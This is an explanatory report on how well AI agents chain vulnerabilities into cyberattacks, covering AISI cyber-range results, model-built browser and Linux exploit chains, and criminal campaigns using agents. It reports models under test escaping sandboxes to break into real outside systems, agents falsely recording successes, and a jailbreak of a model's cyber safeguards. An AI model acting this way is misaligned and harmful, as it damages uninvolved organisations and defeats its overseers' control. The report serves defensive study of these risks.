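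Success also fell with depth. With the full list, Kimi K3 took over the first machine in 73.8% of ranges, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. Jiang and colleagues describe a gap between getting a foothold and completing the attack. That gap came from having to succeed repeatedly, as expected in a long chain. Kimi K3 succeeded at the second and third steps in 87% of the runs that reached each one, so there is no sign that it got worse as it went deeper. However, the runs that reached the later steps may have been on easier ranges.

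Success rates fell only moderately in larger networks. Kimi K3 completed 60.8% of the attacks with about 7 machines visible and 50.2% with about 50. Its median time rose from 33 to 57 minutes, close to the one-hour limit, so the time limit may have caused some of the decline.

Time limits matter even more in a comparison with AISI's results:

| Range | Best result | Limit on each run | What the score counts |
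|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | Long enough for a median of 15.4 hours | Control of the research network |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 | 100 million tokens | Complete 32-step attacks |
| Liu and colleagues' ranges, no hints | GPT-5.5, 31.7% | 500 steps and two hours | Separate targets |
| Jiang and colleagues' ranges, no hints | Kimi K3, 15.4% | 300 turns and one hour | Complete three-step attacks |

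GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than two hours, so all its runs would have counted as failures under a two-hour limit. The scores also measure different things. GPT-5.5 scored similarly on The Last Ones (3 in 10) and on Liu and colleagues' ranges (31.7%), but the first score is a share of complete attacks and the second is a share of targets.

Refusals also make the scores harder to compare. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue for safety reasons, whereas Jiang and colleagues counted refusals as failures. The university scores help show what makes an attack harder, such as decoys or missing information, but they are a poor guide to the most that current models can do, since neither study tested the Astra models or gave its agents more than two hours.

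### Networks without defenders

None of the networks in AISI's tests had active defenders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also had no defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy added protective software, but no person or AI system responded to what the software detected.

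This seriously limits what the results show. By the earlier arithmetic, even a small chance of removal at each failed try would end most long attacks. A defender could also change a stolen password or disconnect a machine, leaving the agent with outdated records, and agents have often handled such surprises badly.

In four of Liu and colleagues' eight networks, agents had to evade protective measures such as antivirus software. Some contained honeypots, decoy systems meant to reveal intruders. In selected networks, an AI agent acted as the defender and reacted to signs such as repeated failed logins. In another test, machines restarted periodically, so an intruder needed a way to get back in.

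The agents could get around some of these defences. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, they could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. A defence that only blocks known malicious files would probably not stop them for long, but a team that investigates its alerts would have had many to follow up. Liu and colleagues' defended networks also differ from the others in layout and number of steps, so comparing their scores would not show how much the defences reduced success.

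The objection matters less when the target is poorly monitored. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours on Zero Energy, and a company with a security team on duty all night could use that time to respond. If nobody checks the retailer's alerts between closing time and morning, an undefended range is a reasonable model of its network, and the fastest run would have finished overnight. AISI similarly concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

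### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI also tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with these models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with restrictions on higher-risk security help and extra vetting for people who want fewer restrictions. Such safeguards can fail. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its protections, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

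Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can remove its safeguards altogether. The developer can't withdraw the model or watch how people use it. Defenders can therefore use the time before open-weight models match the best closed ones to prepare.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from the narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from the simulated networks. In one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

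AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it covers few ranges. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

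At the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens in a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Opus models. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

By December, an open-weight model had made a jump of that kind. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models performed similarly on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and its parameters in November. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

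Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. If an open-weight model followed GPT-6.2 Astra's November launch by 4 to 7 months, one that could solve Zero Energy would appear between March and June 2027. This estimate assumes the gap stays the same for a more difficult kind of attack, which AISI has not yet been able to test.

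## Chains that models found in real software and live systems

The weaknesses in a cyber range designed for agents to attack may differ from those that build up in a system people use for work. In a two-week exercise in mid-2026, AISI had several frontier models attack the cloud platform its own researchers use.

### A five-step path through AISI's platform

The models attacked a staging version of the platform, a separate copy where engineers try out changes. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, this copy held no real data but had the same defences and detection systems as the live platform, and the findings applied to both.

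AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, meaning a command line on one virtual machine. An outsider could get this access with a stolen password, and a dishonest employee would have it from the start. The attacker aimed to gain more rights, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI tried three methods, each taking more human effort to set up than the one before.

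| Method | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | Reviewed a private code repository for security problems | The most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them overrated |
| Autonomous probing | Tried to reach forbidden information from inside the running platform | Found the misconfiguration behind the five-step path |
| A human steering the model | Explored the platform while a security researcher approved each action and pursued the best leads | Found the same misconfiguration |

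The misconfiguration was in how the platform kept its users apart, and AISI had not known about it. An ordinary user could combine five independent steps to gain more rights, move to other users' workloads and read their data, without the victims having to click on anything. One model found this attack for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the problem.

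The whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in tokens, excluding staff time. Reading source code needed little preparation but took the most human time, because only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort the important reports from the rest. An engineer who knew the code well found that many of the reported problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were compromises that AISI had made on purpose, and others were already prevented by a different part of the code that the model hadn't checked.

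The two methods that involved acting on the platform gave AISI more conclusive results. This may be because a model that only reads code can report a weakness without learning whether anything blocks an attacker from using it, while an agent on the running platform learns this by trying the next step.

AISI also checked whether its security products had detected the attack. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI doesn't say whether these alerts came early enough for someone to stop the attack.

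This exercise is the most direct evidence that models can build attack paths out of misconfigurations and excessive rights. Like the retailer's stored password, such weaknesses have no CVE, so researchers can't collect them from public records and usually have to invent them for a cyber range. AISI's engineers had introduced this one by accident, on a platform built for real work. Nobody had known about the path, so the model could not have remembered it from its training data.

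The exercise covered one platform at one organisation, so it can't show how common such paths are elsewhere. The attacker started inside, so it also doesn't show how hard it would have been to get in. AISI doesn't report how many runs failed or how long the successful attack took, so readers can't work out a success rate or the time from entry to control. The staging system also had no real users doing their daily work. They might have noticed something odd, but their normal activity might also have helped to hide the agent.

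### Many findings, few paths

In a June 2026 pilot, teams from nine UK government organisations used frontier models to search their public code repositories, covering much more code than AISI did. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the science and technology department, ran the pilot in weekly sessions. Its *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each.

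The Centre's price isn't comparable to AISI's £150, which is the cost of a working attack. The Centre's figure is the cost per item on a list, and some of those items were problems that departments already knew about and had guarded against. The pilot did find critical weaknesses, some of which could have let outsiders bypass a login or run their own code. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

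People reviewed the results throughout. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, each of which questioned the previous agent's conclusions. One agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line, determined whether the weakness was really exposed and dealt with false alarms. The Centre concluded that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can confirm them, and that a well-designed process mattered more than the choice of model.

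In the pilot, one team ran ordinary scanners, then had a model look for further problems and combine individual findings into attack paths. The Centre doesn't say how many paths the model produced or whether anyone tried one on a running system.

In one finding from the pilot, an outsider could post a comment in a repository behind an important government digital service and make an automated build system run the outsider's code. The Centre says an attacker might then have stolen the build system's credentials and used them to tamper with the project. To show that these steps formed a chain, someone would have had to confirm that the credentials existed and had enough rights for each later step. A model can find every weakness in a path without establishing that each one leads to the next, as happened in Peng and colleagues' test.

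Anthropic has a similar but larger backlog. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software over six months, of which its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. Researchers can also find flaws without Anthropic's restricted models. In *finding zero days with any model*, published on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, an independent researcher describes replicating such discoveries with commercial models and a specialised workflow.

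Models overrate some kinds of flaw less often than they did in AISI's code review. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Most of the flaws they describe were memory-handling errors, which standard tools can confirm by running the program. The severity of a misconfiguration depends more on context, such as who can reach it and what other protections exist.

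### Chains inside browsers and operating systems

As on phones, internal barriers in browsers and operating systems often limit a single flaw to one forbidden action. Linux, for example, places its kernel, the core of the operating system, at a random position in memory. An attacker with a flaw that allows writing to that memory therefore also needs one that allows reading it, to find the right place to write. With both, the attacker can gain full control of the machine.

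In March 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was not yet combining flaws to escape a browser's sandbox, which isolates a web page's code from the rest of the computer. At the time, Anthropic's models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts.

When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so it didn't measure the model's ability to chain flaws. But they also describe nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary Linux user full control. In another case, it wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped the sandbox.

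For several browsers, the model found the flaws and built a first exploit by itself, and researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious. In one case, they extended the exploit so that a single visit to a web page gave the attacker access to the operating system's kernel.

The Linux work includes the clearest figures for cost and time. Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, using additional flaws where needed. In one case, the original flaw let a user read memory one byte at a time. Reading alone can't give anyone more rights, so the model used a second, unrelated flaw to take control. This exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Another took half a day and cost under $1,000. Both relied on a permission that ordinary users don't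 have on most well-secured machines.

These flaws were n-days, so the model might have seen descriptions of them in training, and in a few cases it referred to published instructions. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains their results, because the model wrote similarly complex exploits for previously unknown flaws.

Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Linux's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart but could not turn it into a working exploit.

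Even so, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned that the model could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and assemble those blocks into a complete one.

### The October attacks

By October, an internal Anthropic research model, unreleased and unnamed, had taken over a Linux server through a network. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes this attack and four others by the same model. The table draws on The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), which compared Anthropic's account with public records.

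| Target | What the attack achieved | What it required | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Ran code outside the browser's sandbox | A visit to a malicious page | 20 October |
| Safari | Read data from other sites where the user was signed in | A visit to a malicious page | 29 June |
| Android | Copied data from a locked phone | Physical access to the phone | Fixed, according to Anthropic; no public record found |
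| Windows | Crashed a server repeatedly | A server that accepts a newer web protocol, HTTP/3 | April |
| Linux | Took full control of a server without a login | A server that uses a particular networking option, multipath TCP | 15 October |

The Chrome attack is the best example of chaining because it used four flaws, each of which made the next one useful. The first corrupted memory in the part of Chrome that runs a page's code. The second gave the attacker control of the process that displays the page. The third revealed how a more privileged part of the browser arranged its memory, and the fourth let the attacker run code outside the sandbox. On a standard Mac, the attack opened the calculator within seconds of a page loading. The Hacker News lists only one CVE each for the Windows and Linux attacks, so those are weaker evidence that the model can combine flaws.

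Fixing any one of the four flaws would have broken this chain. But Anthropic had reported 62 serious Chrome flaws to Google, including 13 that allowed an escape from the sandbox. An attacker who had all 62 might have replaced the fixed flaw with another of the same kind.

A software update can close a chain of this kind for everyone who installs it, as Google's did for the Chrome chain. AISI's repair to its cloud path protected only AISI.

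### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can confirm that most of the October flaws existed. The vendors have released fixes, and Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude with finding some of the flaws. The public record for the Windows flaw doesn't name a finder.

Anthropic says the attacks needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but The Hacker News notes that the company doesn't explain what people did at each step. The patches support the claim that the flaws were real and serious, but the claim that one model chained them with little help depends on Anthropic's account.

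In April, outsiders had even less to examine, because vendors had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their reports and exploits, and promised to release the documents within 135 days of telling the developers about each flaw. Once a document is released, anyone can use its fingerprint to confirm that it is the one Anthropic had in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the fingerprint what, if anything, the document contains.

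Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has had related results with Anthropic's models. It built its own system in which a model writes and runs tests to confirm each suspected flaw. Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that even Opus 4.6 found many previously unknown vulnerabilities this way when it searched for sandbox escapes. This supports the claims about finding flaws in complex software, but it doesn't show that the model chained them.

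Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* describes how a researcher at the security company spent four days guiding Claude Opus as it chained two publicly known flaws in an outdated version of Chrome. The researcher chose the second flaw and told the model to connect it to the first. An early part of the exploit also worked on the researcher's everyday browser, which was missing an update. So even a less capable model could assemble a short chain when a skilled person chose the flaws.

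Security companies' tests also suggest that results depend on what the model is given. In April, Unit 42's *Fracturing Software Security With Frontier AI Models* reported that frontier models were strong at finding flaws and exploit chains in source code, but only slightly better than publicly available models on compiled code, which is how most commercial software ships. Anthropic got better results than Unit 42 without source code. Its Mythos Preview model studied 21 security patches for the Windows kernel and built 8 complete attacks that gave a user with few rights full control of the machine. The two results may be compatible, because a patch shows roughly where the flaw is, and a search for unknown flaws has no such clue.

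### Breaches during testing

In several 2026 incidents, agents being tested attacked real systems outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against outside people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, but the most serious attempts failed. The breaches show that agents can get into live systems that nobody had prepared as targets. Anthropic and AISI ran their tests without the safeguards that normally restrict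 these models. Anthropic said in November that its newest Mythos model was better at finding vulnerabilities and less prone to leaving its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

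## Attacks by criminals and spies that used AI agents

Criminals and spies have deliberately used AI agents to attack real organisations, whereas the agents that broke out of tests in 2026 attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

### The first reported cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known early case, now a year old, which the company detected and stopped. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic claims that a Chinese state-sponsored group aimed Claude's coding tool at 30 targets and that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Sceptics questioned the percentage but had little to check it against. The security company Check Point's research arm notes that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the addresses,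 file names and other traces that help outsiders recognise an intrusion. Only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the activity.

Anthropic later wrote that these attackers used about as many techniques as groups it rates medium-risk, and that the campaign stood out because an agent coordinated the techniques.

Weeks later, between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single criminal with a similar set-up broke into nine Mexican government agencies, according to Check Point Research. Investigators recovered a forensic record this time, so the evidence didn't depend on an AI company's account. By July 2026, Check Point had seen attackers use AI in some form at every stage of an attack, from picking targets to stealing data. A Check Point executive said this was not yet fully autonomous hacking, Defense One (2026) reported.

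### The PaperCut campaign, hour by hour

Investigators know far more about the attacks on PaperCut users in August and September 2026. GreyNoise had been tracking one of the intruder's servers since early July, when the intruder was using it to attack other products. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* adds the intruder's target lists, code and notes, which the security company found in a misconfigured folder that anyone on the internet could open.

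Many organisations run PaperCut on their own Windows servers, where it has the highest level of access by default. These servers are usually also part of the organisation's wider network. The attack combined two new flaws. One let an outsider change PaperCut's settings without logging in, and the other let them use those settings to run code on the server.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
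| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:45 | The intruder opens an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and the software from before and after the fix |
| 15:55 | The intruder compares the two versions and develops exploits |
| 16:35 | The intruder builds a practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
| 18:40 | First takeover of a real server, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Domain administrator rights in the same Australian network |
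| 1 September, 08:30 | Full launch, with 11 organisations breached in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last new server taken over |

The intruder reached a real victim just under four hours after starting and had full control of a network a little over two hours later. Most of the time between the advisory and the first of these victims passed before the intruder started work. At the same pace, someone who started on the day of the advisory could have broken into a server that evening.

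It is harder to tell how much AI contributed to this pace, because neither GreyNoise nor Blackpoint Cyber estimates how long the same intruder would have needed without a model. The 26-second burst was probably due more to ordinary automation than to AI, since Blackpoint Cyber found that a conventional program, built to handle up to 200 targets at once, ran the attacks.

It is also unclear whether anyone exploited these flaws before the fix. SC Media's phrase "emergency patches for the actively exploited flaws" suggests that someone did, but it could also describe the flaws' status when SC Media wrote about them, after the campaign. SC Media names no earlier attacker or victim, and GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber describe no attack before 31 August in their accounts. If there were earlier attackers, these accounts don't show whether they worked by hand.

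### From 440 servers to 12 networks

The intruder took control of 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise matched some of them to 395 named organisations but couldn't identify the owners of the rest. Nearly half of the servers, 204, belonged to the education sector, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base.

| How far the intruder got | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran code on the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
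| Harvested credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Took secrets belonging to the operating system or the domain | 147 | 33% |
| Became domain administrator | 12 | 3% |

The drop at the last step is by far the steepest. The intruder held valuable secrets from 147 victims but had used them to take control of the network at no more than 12. In Jiang and colleagues' ranges, Kimi K3 succeeded at 87% of the later steps it reached, but a next step always existed there, and a real network may not have one.

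A list from 1 September in Blackpoint Cyber's files gives the causes of failure for 291 targets. On 161, the attack reached its trigger but the expected output never appeared, and on 56 the server did not accept the changed settings. On another 60, the intruder's code ran but couldn't create an administrator account. Some of those 60 servers denied the request, at least 17 couldn't reach the domain, and 7 weren't running Windows. Security software also blocked some of the intruder's tools. GreyNoise records at least one target where a web application firewall, which inspects traffic before it reaches the server, stopped the attack.

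The figure of 12 is also too low as a measure of what the intruder could have done. GreyNoise says the intruder left some victims alone for days after breaking in. According to its timeline, the intruder broke into 78 organisations and gained 8 domain administrator accounts in the first hour of the full launch. At that rate, 440 servers would have yielded about 45 such accounts. The first targets may have been easier, or the intruder may have stopped pressing the attack on most of the others.

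The count is also a snapshot. On 3 September, the intruder's notes still listed 398 systems for further work, 367 of them marked as failed or incomplete. Stolen credentials can remain useful long after the owner has patched the server, and GreyNoise doesn't know whether the intruder meant to use the access or pass it to other criminals. The total may also omit a known case, because GreyNoise's breakdown by country lists no domain administrator in Australia, although its timeline places the first one there.

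In the networks the intruder did control, getting from first access to domain administrator took between 5 and 144 minutes, not counting days when the intruder left a victim alone. This range omits the networks where the intruder tried but never gained control, so it doesn't show the typical time from entry to control.

### Old weaknesses behind the new flaws

GreyNoise found three routes from the PaperCut server to full control. They correspond closely to the weaknesses in the retailer's attack graph.

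| What gave the intruder full control | Class of weakness | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The server held credentials belonging to a more powerful account | Privilege gap | The password in the settings file |
| The organisation had never fixed two flaws from 2021 | Outdated component | The web server's old component |
| PaperCut ran on the machine that controls the network, or under an account with domain administrator rights | Misconfiguration | The reporting program's excessive rights |

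The two PaperCut flaws were days old, but the three weaknesses further along the attack path could have been in place for years. As at the retailer, installing the fix in time left the rest of the path open. An organisation that patched late but had already dealt with all three weaknesses would have lost control of only one print server.

The routes also differed in how much chaining they required. Where PaperCut ran with full rights, the intruder had little left to do after getting in, which may explain some of the fastest times. The other two routes needed at least one further step inside the network. GreyNoise doesn't say how many of the 12 networks were breached by each route, so the campaign is firm evidence of short chains but weak evidence of long ones. Blackpoint Cyber calls the techniques familiar.

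### What the agents did

GreyNoise describes hundreds of agents that ran inside OpenAI's Codex program but used a DeepSeek model instead of an OpenAI model. On AISI's ranges, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro performed well below the best closed models. An attacker evidently doesn't need a leading model to break into hundreds of poorly protected servers with a known flaw.

A person was still involved. At 16:04 on the first day, the software stopped and prompted the intruder for permission to continue. The notes record work "requested by user" and a long scan that the user interrupted. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Fixed programs checked which servers were reachable, ran the attacks and retried the failures, for up to 100 rounds.

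As far as Blackpoint Cyber can tell, the models' contribution was the work around those programs. Notes at the end of a session recorded what had worked, what was blocking progress and what to try next, so a later session could continue from there. After one long scan wasted time on irrelevant machines, the notes listed a quicker check to run first. When several servers turned out to accept only encrypted connections, a change to the shared code made it possible to complete eight more targets.

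One of the project's checks was reporting success before any connection to the victim existed. The error was identified in the project's notes, and later runs required evidence of a real connection. Lohrasbi and colleagues saw the same kind of error in their tests, where agents recorded successes that had not happened.

Because the project sorted its failures by cause, each retry could differ from the one before. Detection is also less of a setback for an intruder in a campaign of this size. In a single cyber range, removing the agent ends the attack, but a school that removes the intruder from its server does not protect the other 439.

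The intruder tried to exclude 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the list. GreyNoise treats this as agents straying from their instructions, but the intruder may instead have enforced the exclusions late. The recovered files show that the intruder adjusted them during the campaign. One later note includes an instruction for the agents to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new lists, and those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers.

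### From a patch to an attack without a person

The PaperCut intruder supervised a model that helped turn a fix into an exploit. Google has since found a system that does this without supervision.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that a criminal group had used AI to build an exploit for a flaw that had no fix, in an open-source tool that administrators use to manage systems through a web page. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit got around two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. An attacker would presumably still have needed the password, so this flaw was only one step in an attack path.

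The group planned to use the exploit on a mass scale. Google told the developer, who issued a fix. Google's statement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, says only that this "may have prevented" the attack, and SiliconANGLE adds that the criminals' own errors probably got in the way. Techzine reports that Google had no evidence that anyone had used its Gemini models. The case shows that criminals can get a working exploit from AI before a fix exists, though it has no known victims.

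In September, Google still described the change as gradual. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google's researchers had seen agents take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. But they had not yet seen attackers exploit zero-days fully autonomously against real targets, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

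The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had crossed "a significant threshold". The evidence came from another server that its operator had left exposed. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system on that server called exploit_agent, which connects several agents to both frontier and locally run models. When the makers of popular web applications announce a patch, the system compares the code before and after the patch, looks for the flaw it fixes, writes an exploit and runs it. The server also held data stolen from victims. Comments in the files were in Russian, and one referred to the system as a "pilot". The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

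Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, presents this as an attack that AI ran from beginning to end. But Otto quotes Google making a narrower claim, that attackers used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server also had scripts for exploring a network and guessing passwords, later steps that Google's claim doesn't cover. The finding is therefore good evidence that an unattended system can turn a patch into an attack, but much weaker evidence that one can follow an attack path through a company's network. Otto doesn't give the number of victims or the time from patch to attack.

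The November system starts from a patch, so it attacks n-days and doesn't contradict what Google said in September. Whether it was the first of its kind depends on the definition. The security company Sysdig had earlier reported ransomware called JadePuffer, which it believed an agent had operated from start to finish. According to a summary by the consultancy Ankura, that agent got in through a flaw with a 2025 CVE. Google's claim covers finding the flaw and writing the exploit as well as using it.

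Many AI-written exploits fail. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after patches for two PHP flaws were released on 21 October, and that most of them didn't work and probably came from AI. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of websites, so defenders had to find out which exploits worked. An attacker's system can do the same by running each exploit against a target and moving on when it fails.

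### Testing tools in attackers' hands

Attackers can use published agent frameworks instead of building a system like exploit_agent. Developers have released several for penetration testing, which anyone can download and connect to a model. Markovic names five that attackers have used, and Otto reports that two of them, CAIRN and PentAGI, appeared in activity against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. Google also found a China-linked group building its own framework, probably for espionage.

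The most widely discussed of these tools is ARTEX, which appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and agents turn it into actions. Criminals were misusing it by August. In *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, the FBI warns that ARTEX "significantly reduces the time required to chain attack techniques". In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. That interval begins before the break-in, so getting from entry to privileged access must have taken less time. The FBI gives no figure for a typical case.

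According to the alert, the agents exploited software flaws and many weaknesses that would never receive a CVE. They found administrators' passwords in the code of web pages, guessed weak passwords, and used the access that a company had granted to a supplier. They did especially well against systems that get less attention than a company's main products, such as supplier portals, staff apps and old services.

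In South Korea, attacks on financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In the alert's second example, the FBI first wrote that a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The version in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, refers only to "attempted sign-ins" to those systems. Microsoft blames Chinese state-backed attackers for the compromise, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

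As in the PaperCut campaign, attackers seem to prefer cheap models that rarely refuse. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. Unit 42 examined session logs from another attacker, whose agent used DeepSeek to look for vulnerabilities and try public exploits. That attacker had opened Claude Code only to test connections. Some groups don't pay for their models, so the token prices in AISI's tests are no obstacle to them. Greig describes an Amazon study of one operation that stole the keys customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to run agents that looked for more.

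The tools are fast but easy to notice. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code. The FBI also describes noisy activity that may well set off alerts, but warns that defenders have little time to act on them. Unlike AISI's ranges, some of these networks had defences that could respond. In at least one intrusion, agents tried several ways of reaching the machines that control a Windows network, but security software blocked them. Other agents listed the Windows machines that lacked a particular security product. Google expects later tools to be stealthier.

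ARTEX's developer, who said the tool was for authorised testing, removed it from GitHub on 8 October, but this did little to limit its spread, as copies and a commercial version remained. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

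On 5 December, the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to agent frameworks in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean the AI in these tools, says that attacks using these frameworks "rapidly chain together multiple low-level misconfigurations" to gain administrative control. The notice is the clearest official statement that attackers are using AI to do what the stranger did to the retailer. ThreatRoundup points out that the notice doesn't name any victims or give the number of incidents, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

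## How the exploitation window is measured

The PaperCut intruder took over the first server four days after the maker published its advisory, but only four hours after starting work. If other attackers were already using the flaws, as SC Media's wording suggests, the first attack came before the fix. Someone writing a headline about how fast attackers exploit new flaws could therefore report four days, four hours or a negative number for the same event.

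The word "window" also causes confusion because writers use it to mean two different things. The security company Rapid7 (2026) means the defenders' grace period when it warns that "the predictive window has collapsed". Other writers mean the attacker's opportunity. For example, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) describes "a critical window of risk" while developers are still using AI to strengthen existing software.

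If attackers had first used the flaw in the retailer's component on day 1 instead of day 9, the grace period would have been shorter and the attackers' opportunity longer. A writer could correctly report that the exploitation window had shrunk or that it had grown, depending on which period they meant.

### Where each count starts and stops

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, has the longest series. Its time to exploit is the average number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack, with attacks before the fix counted as negative. For the earliest figures, *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) used the first reported attack with a specific date. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* describes the count as starting at disclosure instead. This makes no difference for most flaws, since 59% of those studied in *Think Fast* got a fix on the day of disclosure, but the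 average gap between disclosure and fix was about nine days.

Rapid7 measures the window from a flaw's publication to the day CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds it to the KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Rapid7's analysis focuses on newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10.

VulnCheck, a company that keeps a longer list of exploited flaws, reports the share of them that attackers had exploited by the day the CVE was published. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses that day as a stand-in for when defenders usually learn of a flaw. Each year's list includes flaws of any age if the first evidence of an attack appeared that year.

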